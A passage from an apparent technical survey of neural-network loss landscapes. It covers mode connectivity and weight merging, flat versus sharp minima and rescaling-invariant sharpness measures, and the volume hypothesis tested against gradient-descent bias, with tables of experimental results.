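| ViT-L (images) | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8% and 83.0% accuracy | 69.4% accuracy |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | perplexity 71 and 65 | perplexity 82 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | perplexity 13.2 and 13.0 | perplexity 15.7 |
| HF, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | perplexity 15.7 and 15.0 | perplexity 26.7 |
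| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | perplexity 10.8 and 11.6 | perplexity 51.8 |

Li and Shen describe the barriers of the billion-weight models as small. A barrier of 0.18 means perplexity rises by about 20%, but in OLMo perplexity rises more than fourfold. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as model size.

The figures for language models may also understate how much the loss rises along the path. Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text, which could fit the mixtures to that text but couldn't change what the two ends compute. One-tenth of the way along the path between the 6.9-billion-weight models, perplexity is 9.7, well below either end. The loss rises by 0.48 from there to the midpoint, compared with 0.18 when measured from the ends.

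On the other hand, better searches for an alignment may lower the barriers further. Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one, since any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single relative one. Yet transforming both reduced the barrier for the 160-million-weight models from 0.27 to 0.18, apparently because gradient descent works better that way. The barrier that remains after alignment may therefore come from the search and not from the landscape.

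### The effect of width and of the optimizer

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that width can remove barriers without any reordering of neurons. Width is usually thought to help because a wider network has more possible orders, so a good one is more likely to exist. The researchers averaged the weights of independently trained networks up to 32 times the usual width. On CIFAR-10, the remaining barrier was 0.07 for VGG-11 and 0.09 for ResNet-20, and weight matching raised both to about 0.17 to 0.18. These figures depend on temperature calibration, which multiplies the network's final scores by a constant. This changes how confident the predictions are but not which label ranks first.

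When A and B are this wide, each network's weights have almost no effect on the other's hidden values. The averaged network therefore carries out both computations at once, and its output is proportional to the sum of the two outputs. Averaging halves the signal at every layer, so the output is too small, and calibration corrects this. Both computations fit because each network's weight matrices respond to only a few directions in a wide layer. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the matrices responded to more directions and the effect disappeared.

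Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, got a similar effect at smaller widths by ordering the units so that the two networks interfere least. This is the opposite of weight matching, which orders them to make the networks as similar as possible. For VGG-11 networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10, the averaged network was 87.1% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the originals, 80.4% for weight matching and 60.9% for plain averaging.

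The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, also affects which solutions are connected. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, the standard choice for large networks, with the newer Muon. With weight decay, AdamW limits the size of any single weight in its solutions, while Muon limits how far a weight matrix can stretch its input. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. But they also constructed a task for a network with two hidden units in which every path between the AdamW solutions and the Muon solutions reaches a loss of at least ½.

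No such separation was found in small GPT-2 models. Between models trained with the same optimizer on five text collections, barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 remained on the straight line after learned matching. Adding a single bend to the path reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. A path with one bend also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, with losses between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points examined.

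### Averaging and merging

The main practical use of these results is to combine networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and is usually more accurate than any one of them, but every member has to run on every input. Averaging the weights instead gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. This works only if the loss is low at the averaged weights, so it fails when a high loss barrier separates the networks.

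Weight averaging works well for networks fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) from the same pretrained model, because they share most of their training. Exceptions include text classifiers that fall into separate basins according to how they generalize. Networks with no shared training usually need alignment before averaging.

Merging could help organizations that can't pool their data for reasons such as privacy. Ainsworth and colleagues simulated this by splitting the 100 categories of an image collection into two halves. They trained one network on 80% of the images from the first half and 20% from the second, and the other network on the rest. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not higher accuracy. An ensemble of the two original networks did better, and so did a single network trained on all the data.

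The low-interference method can also merge networks that have learned different tasks. Ito and colleagues trained one residual network on five CIFAR-10 categories and another on the other five, both using the same five output labels. After reordering, they added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking signal. The merged network labelled 83.3% of test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble.

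Low-loss paths can also reduce the training needed for an ensemble. Since other good networks lie near any solution, Garipov and colleagues took a trained network, repeatedly raised and lowered its learning rate, and saved a copy for the ensemble each time the rate reached its minimum. Five extra epochs of this training reduced the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.56 percentage points.

### Why connected networks need not behave alike

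A low-loss path is weak evidence that networks converge to functionally similar solutions, which is what Li and Shen take their results to suggest. Each network along the path has a low average loss on the data used to measure the loss, but the two at the ends already had low losses, so the path adds no new limit on how much they disagree.

The absence of a barrier between two networks is weak evidence that they compute the same function. In the model g = a·x1 + b·x2, where x1 and x2 are always equal in training, there is no barrier between the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet they give opposite outputs for the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1. A barrier is equally weak evidence that two networks differ, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network are separated by a barrier but compute the same function.

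Large networks on low-loss paths also differ in their predictions. Garipov and colleagues made ensembles of two networks, one at the end of a path and the other further along it. When the second network was 40% of the way along, the ensemble was as accurate as one made from the two ends. An ensemble gains accuracy only if its members make different mistakes, so the networks along the path can't all be computing the same function. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared predictions directly on CIFAR-10 and found them dissimilar along a path on which the loss barely changed. Networks can disagree even when they share early training and are joined by a straight path. Yunis found that the endpoints of a low-loss convex hull were all highly accurate but had only a small number of correct predictions in common.

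The path can depend on the data used to find it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) makes this point about curved paths, and it also applies to learned matching, because both methods lower the loss on particular examples. Li and Shen tested their merged Pythia models, which have one billion weights, on questions unrelated to the alignment. Accuracy fell from 84% for an original model to 64% on a set of science questions, and from 71% to 56%, not far above chance, on a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning. Li and Shen note that they used little data for the alignment and none from such tasks.

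Performance on other data can also improve along a path. Zhang and colleagues joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, both trained on Wikipedia text, by a path with a small barrier on that text. On a collection of stories, the loss along part of the same path fell below the loss interpolated between the path's two ends. They suggest using such paths to choose a model for unfamiliar data, which is useful only if the networks on a path behave differently.

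## Flat and sharp minima, and whether flatness predicts test accuracy

A minimum is flat if the training loss rises slowly when the weights move a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. If they are right, flatness could help researchers choose between networks that fit the training data equally well. Several experiments support the idea, but the usual measures of sharpness are flawed because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its measured sharpness without changing any of its outputs.

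### Measures of sharpness

When the weights move a small distance r from a minimum in a direction of curvature λ, the loss rises by about ½λr². Three common measures build on this:

- The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues. It gives the average effect of random changes. If every weight receives independent noise of variance s², the loss rises on average by about ½s² times the trace.
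- The worst loss within a small radius ε is the highest loss at any point up to a distance ε from the minimum. Researchers usually subtract the loss at the minimum itself. For small ε, the remaining rise is about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue.

At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so its largest eigenvalue and trace are both 2. Within a radius of 0.1, the loss rises from 0 to at most 0.011.

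### Why flat minima might do better

The oldest argument that flat minima should do better on new data is that their weights can be written down in fewer bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), reasoned that rounding the weights does little harm at a flat minimum, so each weight needs only a few digits. For example, a weight between −1 and 1 that tolerates an error of 0.1 needs only 10 possible values, or about 3.3 bits. If it tolerates an error of only 0.001, it needs 1,000 values, or about 10 bits. Few networks have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the training data by luck. If one does fit, it should therefore also do well on new data.

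Their later paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), the 1997 paper also argues that overall flatness isn't enough for a short description, and that the minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

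A second argument relies on the intuition, described in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026), that the loss on new data is a randomly perturbed version of the training loss. If the perturbation moves the minimum a distance s in a direction of curvature λ, a network at the old minimum has a loss about ½λs² above the loss at the new one. This difference is smaller when the minimum is flatter.

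### Small and large batches

The idea gained wide attention through experiments on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on images and speech, five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing 10% of the training data. Both batch sizes gave training accuracies above 98%, but the large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times as sharp, by a version of the worst-loss measure. The loss around them rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

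Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this. To test the idea, they trained a network with small batches and started large-batch runs from the weights it had reached after each epoch. The runs that started early ended at sharp minima with low accuracy, while those that started later ended at flatter minima and were more accurate.

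However, a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. For handwritten digits, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. For one of the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

Large batches don't have to reduce accuracy. A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that Hoffer and colleagues, in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), eliminated the accuracy gap by adapting the number of updates. It also reports that Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up.

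Keskar and colleagues' own results show that better accuracy doesn't require a flat minimum. With heavily augmented training images, the large-batch version of their deeper CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the small-batch version. Yet the large-batch version's sharpness was still 271. Small-batch training gave a sharpness of 13 without augmentation, and they say the values were similar with it.

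### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness can change when the function doesn't. In the two-weight network, every minimum has the form (a, 1/a) and computes f(x) = x. The non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian there is

a² + 1/a²,

which is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. The trace has the same values. The worst loss within a radius of 0.1 rises from 0.011 to about 0.5, because the circle around (10, 0.1) contains the point (10, 0), where the network returns 0 for every input. By all three measures, (10, 0.1) is much sharper than (1, 1), yet the two networks get exactly the same test examples right.

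The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. If we multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α, the curvature is divided by α² for the first layer and multiplied by α² for the second. So for every minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another that computes the same function and has an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

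Volume also fails as a measure of flatness, because it can be infinite. In the two-weight network, the region with a loss below a small tolerance is a strip around the hyperbola. The strip gets thinner as w1 grows, but so slowly that its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that nearly every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume in this sense, so volume cannot rank these minima. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by measuring how fast the volume near a solution shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

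The objection weakens the description-length argument less than it weakens the eigenvalue measures that people use in its place. At (1, 1), an error of 0.1 in either weight changes the output by 10%. At (10, 0.1), the same change takes an error of 1 in w1 or 0.01 in w2. So w2 needs one more digit of precision and w1 needs one fewer, which leaves the total about the same, but the largest eigenvalue reflects only the weight that needs more precision.

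Dinh and colleagues' proof rules out any general law that flatter minima, by these measures, have higher test accuracy. It doesn't show that training ends at such lopsided settings. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w1² − w2² constant, so a run can reach (10, 0.1) only if that difference is about 100 at the start, which is impossible with small starting weights. Sharpness could therefore still help predict test accuracy among solutions from a single training recipe. Comparisons between recipes are less reliable because each recipe may balance the layers differently.

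### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

Several researchers have responded by defining measures that don't depend on the scale of the layers.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the worst rise in loss when the allowed change to each weight is proportional to the weight's size. In the two-weight network, this means multiplying w1 by 1 + δ1 and w2 by 1 + δ2, with limits on δ1 and δ2. At any minimum (a, 1/a), the loss becomes

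½((1 + δ1)(1 + δ2) − 1)²,

which doesn't depend on a. The measure assumes that proportional changes are the right ones to compare. It doesn't cover symmetries such as the rotations of a transformer's residual stream, which change the sizes of individual weights in a different way.

Petzka and colleagues define relative flatness as the curvature in the last layer multiplied by products of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to w2 is w1², and its product with w2² is 1 at every minimum. The theory behind relative flatness assumes that small changes in the last hidden values don't change the correct label, so it suits classification better than regression.

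Relative flatness takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use an upper bound instead, but this bound can differ between classifiers that make identical predictions. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output stays the same when the same amount is added to every score. Adding the same vector to the weights of every output unit therefore doesn't change the predictions. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, proves that this leaves the exact relative flatness unchanged but can make the bound arbitrarily large. Even switching between two standard ways of writing the same classifier doubles the bound on average.

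This affects one of the few attempts at a causal test. Han and colleagues (2025) used the bound as a training penalty to find out whether flatness is necessary for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises. In 45 paired tests, Opazo took two networks with different weights that computed the same function and applied one training step with the penalty, after which they computed different functions. Subtracting the mean of the output units' weights from each output unit's weights removes this discrepancy, and gives the lowest value of the bound among all the equivalent settings.

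Other researchers use the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. Any smooth change of coordinates affects G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same. But the definition requires G to have an inverse. In the two-weight network it has none, because moving along the curve of minima doesn't change the predictions. G also has no inverse in any other network with a continuous symmetry such as rescaling.

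In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. In their experiments with small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the estimate tracked generalisation better than the ordinary trace did.

Complete invariance can also remove useful information. With squared error and a perfect fit, H is proportional to G on the training inputs. Excluding the directions in which both are zero, the trace of G⁻¹H is proportional to the number of remaining directions, which is usually the number of training examples. The trace is therefore the same for solutions that do well on new data and solutions that do badly.

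### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A different kind of evidence comes from training methods that look for flat minima. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known one, abbreviated SAM. Its goal is to minimise the worst loss within a radius ρ of the weights, with weight decay added. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each update uses an approximation:

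1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Take an ascent step of length ρ, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖. This is roughly the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient g′ there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and take a descent step with the new gradient, to w − η·g′.

SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still did better on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with every architecture they tried. Averaged over five runs, it reduced the error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and the error of a larger network on CIFAR-100 from 19.7% to 14.6%.

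These results show that SAM improves accuracy, but not necessarily because it finds flatter minima. In the two-weight network, SAM does find them. Each step shrinks w1² − w2², so the weights slowly drift along the valley towards (1, 1), its flattest point. For example, one step from (2, 0.51) with ρ = η = 0.1 lowers w1² − w2² from 3.74 to 3.73. But every minimum on the way computes the same function, so the drift doesn't improve accuracy.

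Foret and colleagues left some second-derivative terms out of SAM to save time. Putting them back brings the calculation closer to the stated goal, but it made the results worse in an initial experiment. This is another reason to doubt that SAM works only by lowering the worst-case loss, because we would then expect the more exact version to do at least as well.

Foret and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. It combines the worst training loss within a radius ρ of the weights with a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ², where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. The bound depends on more than sharpness, and a network with a lower bound than another can still have a higher loss on new data.

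### Correlations between sharpness and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison of possible predictors in 2019, testing more than 40 measures. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that the sharpness measures were among the best at predicting generalisation. Such results encouraged work on methods that look for flat minima, including *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025). That paper cites an earlier finding that sharpness is correlated with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A correlation between sharpness and accuracy across networks trained with different settings may therefore reflect the effect of the settings on both.

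Čović and colleagues examined variation within and between optimizers. They tuned the settings of SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon, then used each to train a convolutional network 64 times on CIFAR-10. They compared sharpness with the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus accuracy on held-out data).

With a fixed learning rate, sharper solutions had larger gaps. Within each optimizer, the gap had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the largest Hessian eigenvalue and 0.45 to 0.69 with adaptive sharpness. Adaptive sharpness thus accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap.

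They did not find this correlation when the learning rate fell steadily during training, which is closer to normal practice and gave better accuracy. The runs were probably too similar to show it. Within each optimizer, the standard deviation of the gap was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 to 5.1 points at the fixed rate.

The relationship also did not hold between optimizers. At the fixed learning rate, one version of Muon had less than half the adaptive sharpness of SGD, but both had an average gap of 7 points. With the falling learning rate, that version was more than twice as sharp as SGD, yet its accuracy was 94%, compared with 92% for SGD.

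### Better networks at sharper minima

In some comparisons, the better networks are consistently sharper. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained several architectures with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, which are common aids to generalisation. For each of ten seeds, every version had the same starting weights and data order. The table shows their averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

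| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The plain networks were the flattest and the least accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a complex function can be the right one.

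In a simpler test, they trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. The networks were sharper when the circles were closer together, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Because the data differed between the conditions, this shows that a harder task can produce sharper solutions, but not what sharpness means when comparing two solutions to the same task.

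The largest differences in sharpness in the table may partly reflect how closely the networks fit the training data. As a classifier becomes more certain of its answers on that data, its loss surface becomes flatter. With two classes, the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. The plain networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to p = 0.9999. The networks trained with augmentation and SAM got 2.3% of the training examples wrong, which by itself implies a loss more than 100 times higher, so their looser fit may account for part of their sharpness. This explanation is less convincing for SAM alone, where training accuracy stayed at 100% while sharpness doubled and test accuracy rose by 7 points.

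Mason-Williams and colleagues didn't measure the worst loss within the radius ρ, which SAM is designed to reduce, so their results don't show that SAM fails to reduce it. They measured relative flatness, the Fisher–Rao norm (which multiplies slopes of the loss by the weights) and the average change in loss after tiny random steps. Sharper networks also weren't always more accurate. With a very small ρ of 0.0025, SAM gave flatter networks than plain training and slightly better accuracy, 73.3%. With ρ = 0.25, accuracy rose to 83.5% and relative flatness rose to 4,876 (higher values mean sharper networks). With ρ = 0.5, the networks were similarly sharp, but accuracy was only 62.9%.

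### When flatness separates solutions

Flatness is most useful when solutions differ greatly in quality but their training was otherwise similar, as in the runs at a fixed learning rate. Memorisation is another example. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave some of the circle points random labels, the networks that learned these labels were much sharper than networks trained on the correct labels, and generally less accurate on test points. Even in these cases, the comparison needs a measure that rescaling doesn't affect and networks that fit the training data about equally closely.

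If two solutions have the same accuracy, we can infer little about how they behave from a difference in sharpness. In Čović and colleagues' experiments with the falling learning rate, SGD and Adam both reached 92% accuracy, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged about 3 for SGD and 105 for Adam. In the table above, weight decay raised relative flatness from 35 to 60 and left test accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy on corrupted images was 58.6% with and without weight decay, and the disagreement rate between seeds was about 28% in both cases.

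Networks with similar accuracy can differ in sharpness and behaviour, but sharpness doesn't show which network is better. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that networks reached 50.3% accuracy with plain training and 50.8% with augmentation. The augmented networks were 54 times as sharp by the Fisher–Rao norm. They classified 34.5% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 28.3% for the plainly trained networks. But they also disagreed with each other more often, on 54% of test images compared with 39%.

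Equally sharp solutions don't always behave the same way either. In the model g = a·x1 + b·x2, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give opposite answers on unfamiliar inputs. Yet the Hessian of the squared error is the same for every a and b, so its largest eigenvalue and trace are the same at both solutions, as is the worst loss within any given radius. By symmetry, the two solutions also have the same adaptive sharpness. All these measures use only the training loss, and both solutions give the same output on every training example.

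## Why training reaches some solutions and not others

Cooper's construction shows that a wide network can fit its training data perfectly and still get every test example wrong, but this rarely happens with trained networks. There are two main explanations. The first is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, so it tends to reach solutions that generalise, meaning that they do well on new data as well as the training data. The second is the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that solutions that generalise fill much more of weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method that fits the training data will end at a good one.

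A method called guess and check can test the volume hypothesis. It draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until a network fits the training data. It uses no gradients, so it doesn't have gradient descent's bias, and it finds each kind of solution in proportion to its volume. If the hypothesis is right, networks found this way should generalise about as well as trained ones.

### What each explanation predicts

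Gradient descent and guess and check can give different results even in the model g = a·x1 + b·x2. In training, x1 and x2 are always equal, so every a and b with a + b = 1 fits the data. The loss has the same slope with respect to a and b, so gradient descent never changes a − b. If a and b start near zero, they always end near ½. If guess and check instead draws a and b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it ends at a random point close to the line a + b = 1. The standard deviation of a − b is then 1.4, the same as it would be without any training data. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the output is a − b, so gradient descent gives about 0 every time, while guess and check gives a random number.

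In larger networks, the architecture makes some functions far more common than others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that the probability of getting a particular function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and is highest for simple functions. If each draw gives the correct function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. When p is fairly large, it stops after few draws, so a wrong function is unlikely to fit the data by luck. Pakman and colleagues therefore see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias towards simple functions. They object to treating volume as the basic explanation because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

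The two explanations can also both be partly right. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, compare two regions of weight space, A and B, that both have a low training loss:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [ρ(A)/ρ(B)].

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the probability that random starting weights lie in it, and ρ = P/V measures how much training favours the region relative to its volume. In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the last term is zero whenever the losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. A weaker version requires only that the volume term be larger than the last term.

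### Estimating the volume of a basin

The usual way to estimate the volume of the basin around a solution is to measure how far it extends in random directions:

1. Pick a random direction and move away from the solution until the loss passes a chosen threshold. Record the distance r.
2. Repeat this for K directions.
3. Raise each distance to the power n, the number of weights, and average the results. Multiply the average by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

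In symbols, V ≈ V_ball · (r₁ⁿ + … + r_Kⁿ)/K. The method measures only the part of the basin that straight lines from the solution can reach, so it misses the rest of a curved valley. The full volume can also be infinite, as in the two-weight network. Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite values by instead measuring the probability, which is at most 1, that random starting weights fall in the region.

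A more serious problem is that the estimate is usually far too low when there are many weights. For example, a basin in 1,000 dimensions shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half, has 10^500 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go, so almost every random direction reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4. The estimate is therefore around 10^148 times the volume of the ball, about 350 orders of magnitude too low. The formula would give the right answer on average, but only because of directions so rare that no realistic sample includes one.

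For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose find that the estimate is almost certainly millions of orders of magnitude too low, and that more samples hardly help. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so the higher of two estimates for the same basin is usually better. Scherlis and Belrose raised the estimates by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found these directions using information that the Adam optimizer already stores. They don't know how close the new estimates are to the true values. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of randomly drawing a network with almost the same predictions.

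Researchers mostly compare volumes between solutions, which is safer if the errors in the estimates are similar. But in a bowl-shaped basin with many dimensions, the distance to the edge in a typical random direction depends only on the average curvature, so these comparisons are close to comparisons of sharpness.

In 2020 Huang, Emam and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones, which fit the same training data but also learn wrong answers for extra examples. The poisoned networks generalised badly and had smaller basins. Scherlis and Belrose found the same for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. These results match the volume hypothesis but test it only weakly, because a poisoned network has to fit more examples, which alone could make its basin smaller.

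### Better solutions in smaller basins

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, made a fairer comparison by adding examples with correct labels. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They then estimated the size of each network's basin using 500 random directions. They counted a point as inside the basin if its loss was below 0.1 on a small subset of images that all the networks had trained on.

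Measured on the small subset, the networks trained only on that subset had the largest basins, while those trained on more data had smaller, sharper basins but generalised much better. Test accuracy was 97.7% after training on all of MNIST and 67.5% after training on 0.1% of it, or 60 images. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 75.5% and 23.0%.

Training on 60 images never produces the 97.7% network, even though that network also fits those images. Basin volume can explain this, because the network's basin is much smaller than others. But the result also counts against the idea that solutions in large basins generalise best. It suggests that training tends to find large basins, and that these contain good solutions only when there are enough data.

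As Fan and colleagues added data, nearly all basins shrank, and the basins of networks that hadn't trained on the new data shrank fastest. Solutions that had been relatively sharp ended up with the largest basins. In the fully connected MNIST network, the largest distance to the edge of the basin was roughly proportional to D^−0.18, where D is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data reduced it by about a third. Adding examples with wrong labels shrank basins more than adding the same number with correct labels, so most sharp solutions probably do generalise badly.

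There were exceptions on a spiral-shaped classification task and on clock arithmetic, where the solutions that training found sometimes had smaller basins than solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together fill more space than a few large ones. The method measures one basin at a time, so it can't test this. The differences in volume on these tasks were also no larger than the differences between seeds.

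The results are compatible with the finding that flatter solutions are sometimes more accurate. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and used SAM or smaller batches, solutions in larger basins were more accurate. The relationship between basin volume and accuracy seems to depend on whether the solutions differ because of the training method or the data.

### Random sampling compared with gradient descent

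Direct tests of guess and check have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found it about as good as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later identified problems with that comparison and found that guess and check did worse, especially in wide networks. Their experiments had only two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of draws needed grows quickly with both. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular dynamics to study larger datasets. They found that, in many cases, typical low-loss networks generalised as well as, or better than, networks trained with carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent.

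Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested datasets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so that the volume of a set of solutions is just the number of settings in it. There are far too many settings to check one by one. Instead, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, using a random walk called the Wang–Landau algorithm:

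1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore moves towards combinations of accuracies that seem rare.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor greater than 1 (about 2.7 at first), which makes another visit less likely.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, bring the factor closer to 1 and continue.

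The longest calculation ran for nearly four weeks, with almost a billion steps for each walk. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data, which is the accuracy that guess and check would typically give. The table shows the results for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of pictures of clothing.

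| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. The evidence is clearest between 30 and 300 images, where the advantage of gradient-based training shrank in all six combinations of network and dataset. Between 300 and 600 images, the advantage of stochastic gradient descent shrank in only three of the six.

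The conclusion also depends on how gradient descent's advantage is measured. For the basic network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. In every comparison at 600 images, random sampling still trailed gradient descent by 5 to 14 percentage points. The gap may close with larger datasets, but these results don't show that it does.

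### The effect of width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that the architecture can determine whether gradient descent is necessary. They studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, as in a deep linear network, and some of the results also allow an activation function between them. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is the size of the inner ones.

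As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a network at random and ignoring the training data. In very wide models, the entries of the product behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about unrelated ones, just as fixing a + b gave no information about a − b. The theorem covers odd activation functions, such as tanh, but not the ReLU. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in wide linear models of depth two, so in that case it is provably better than guess and check.

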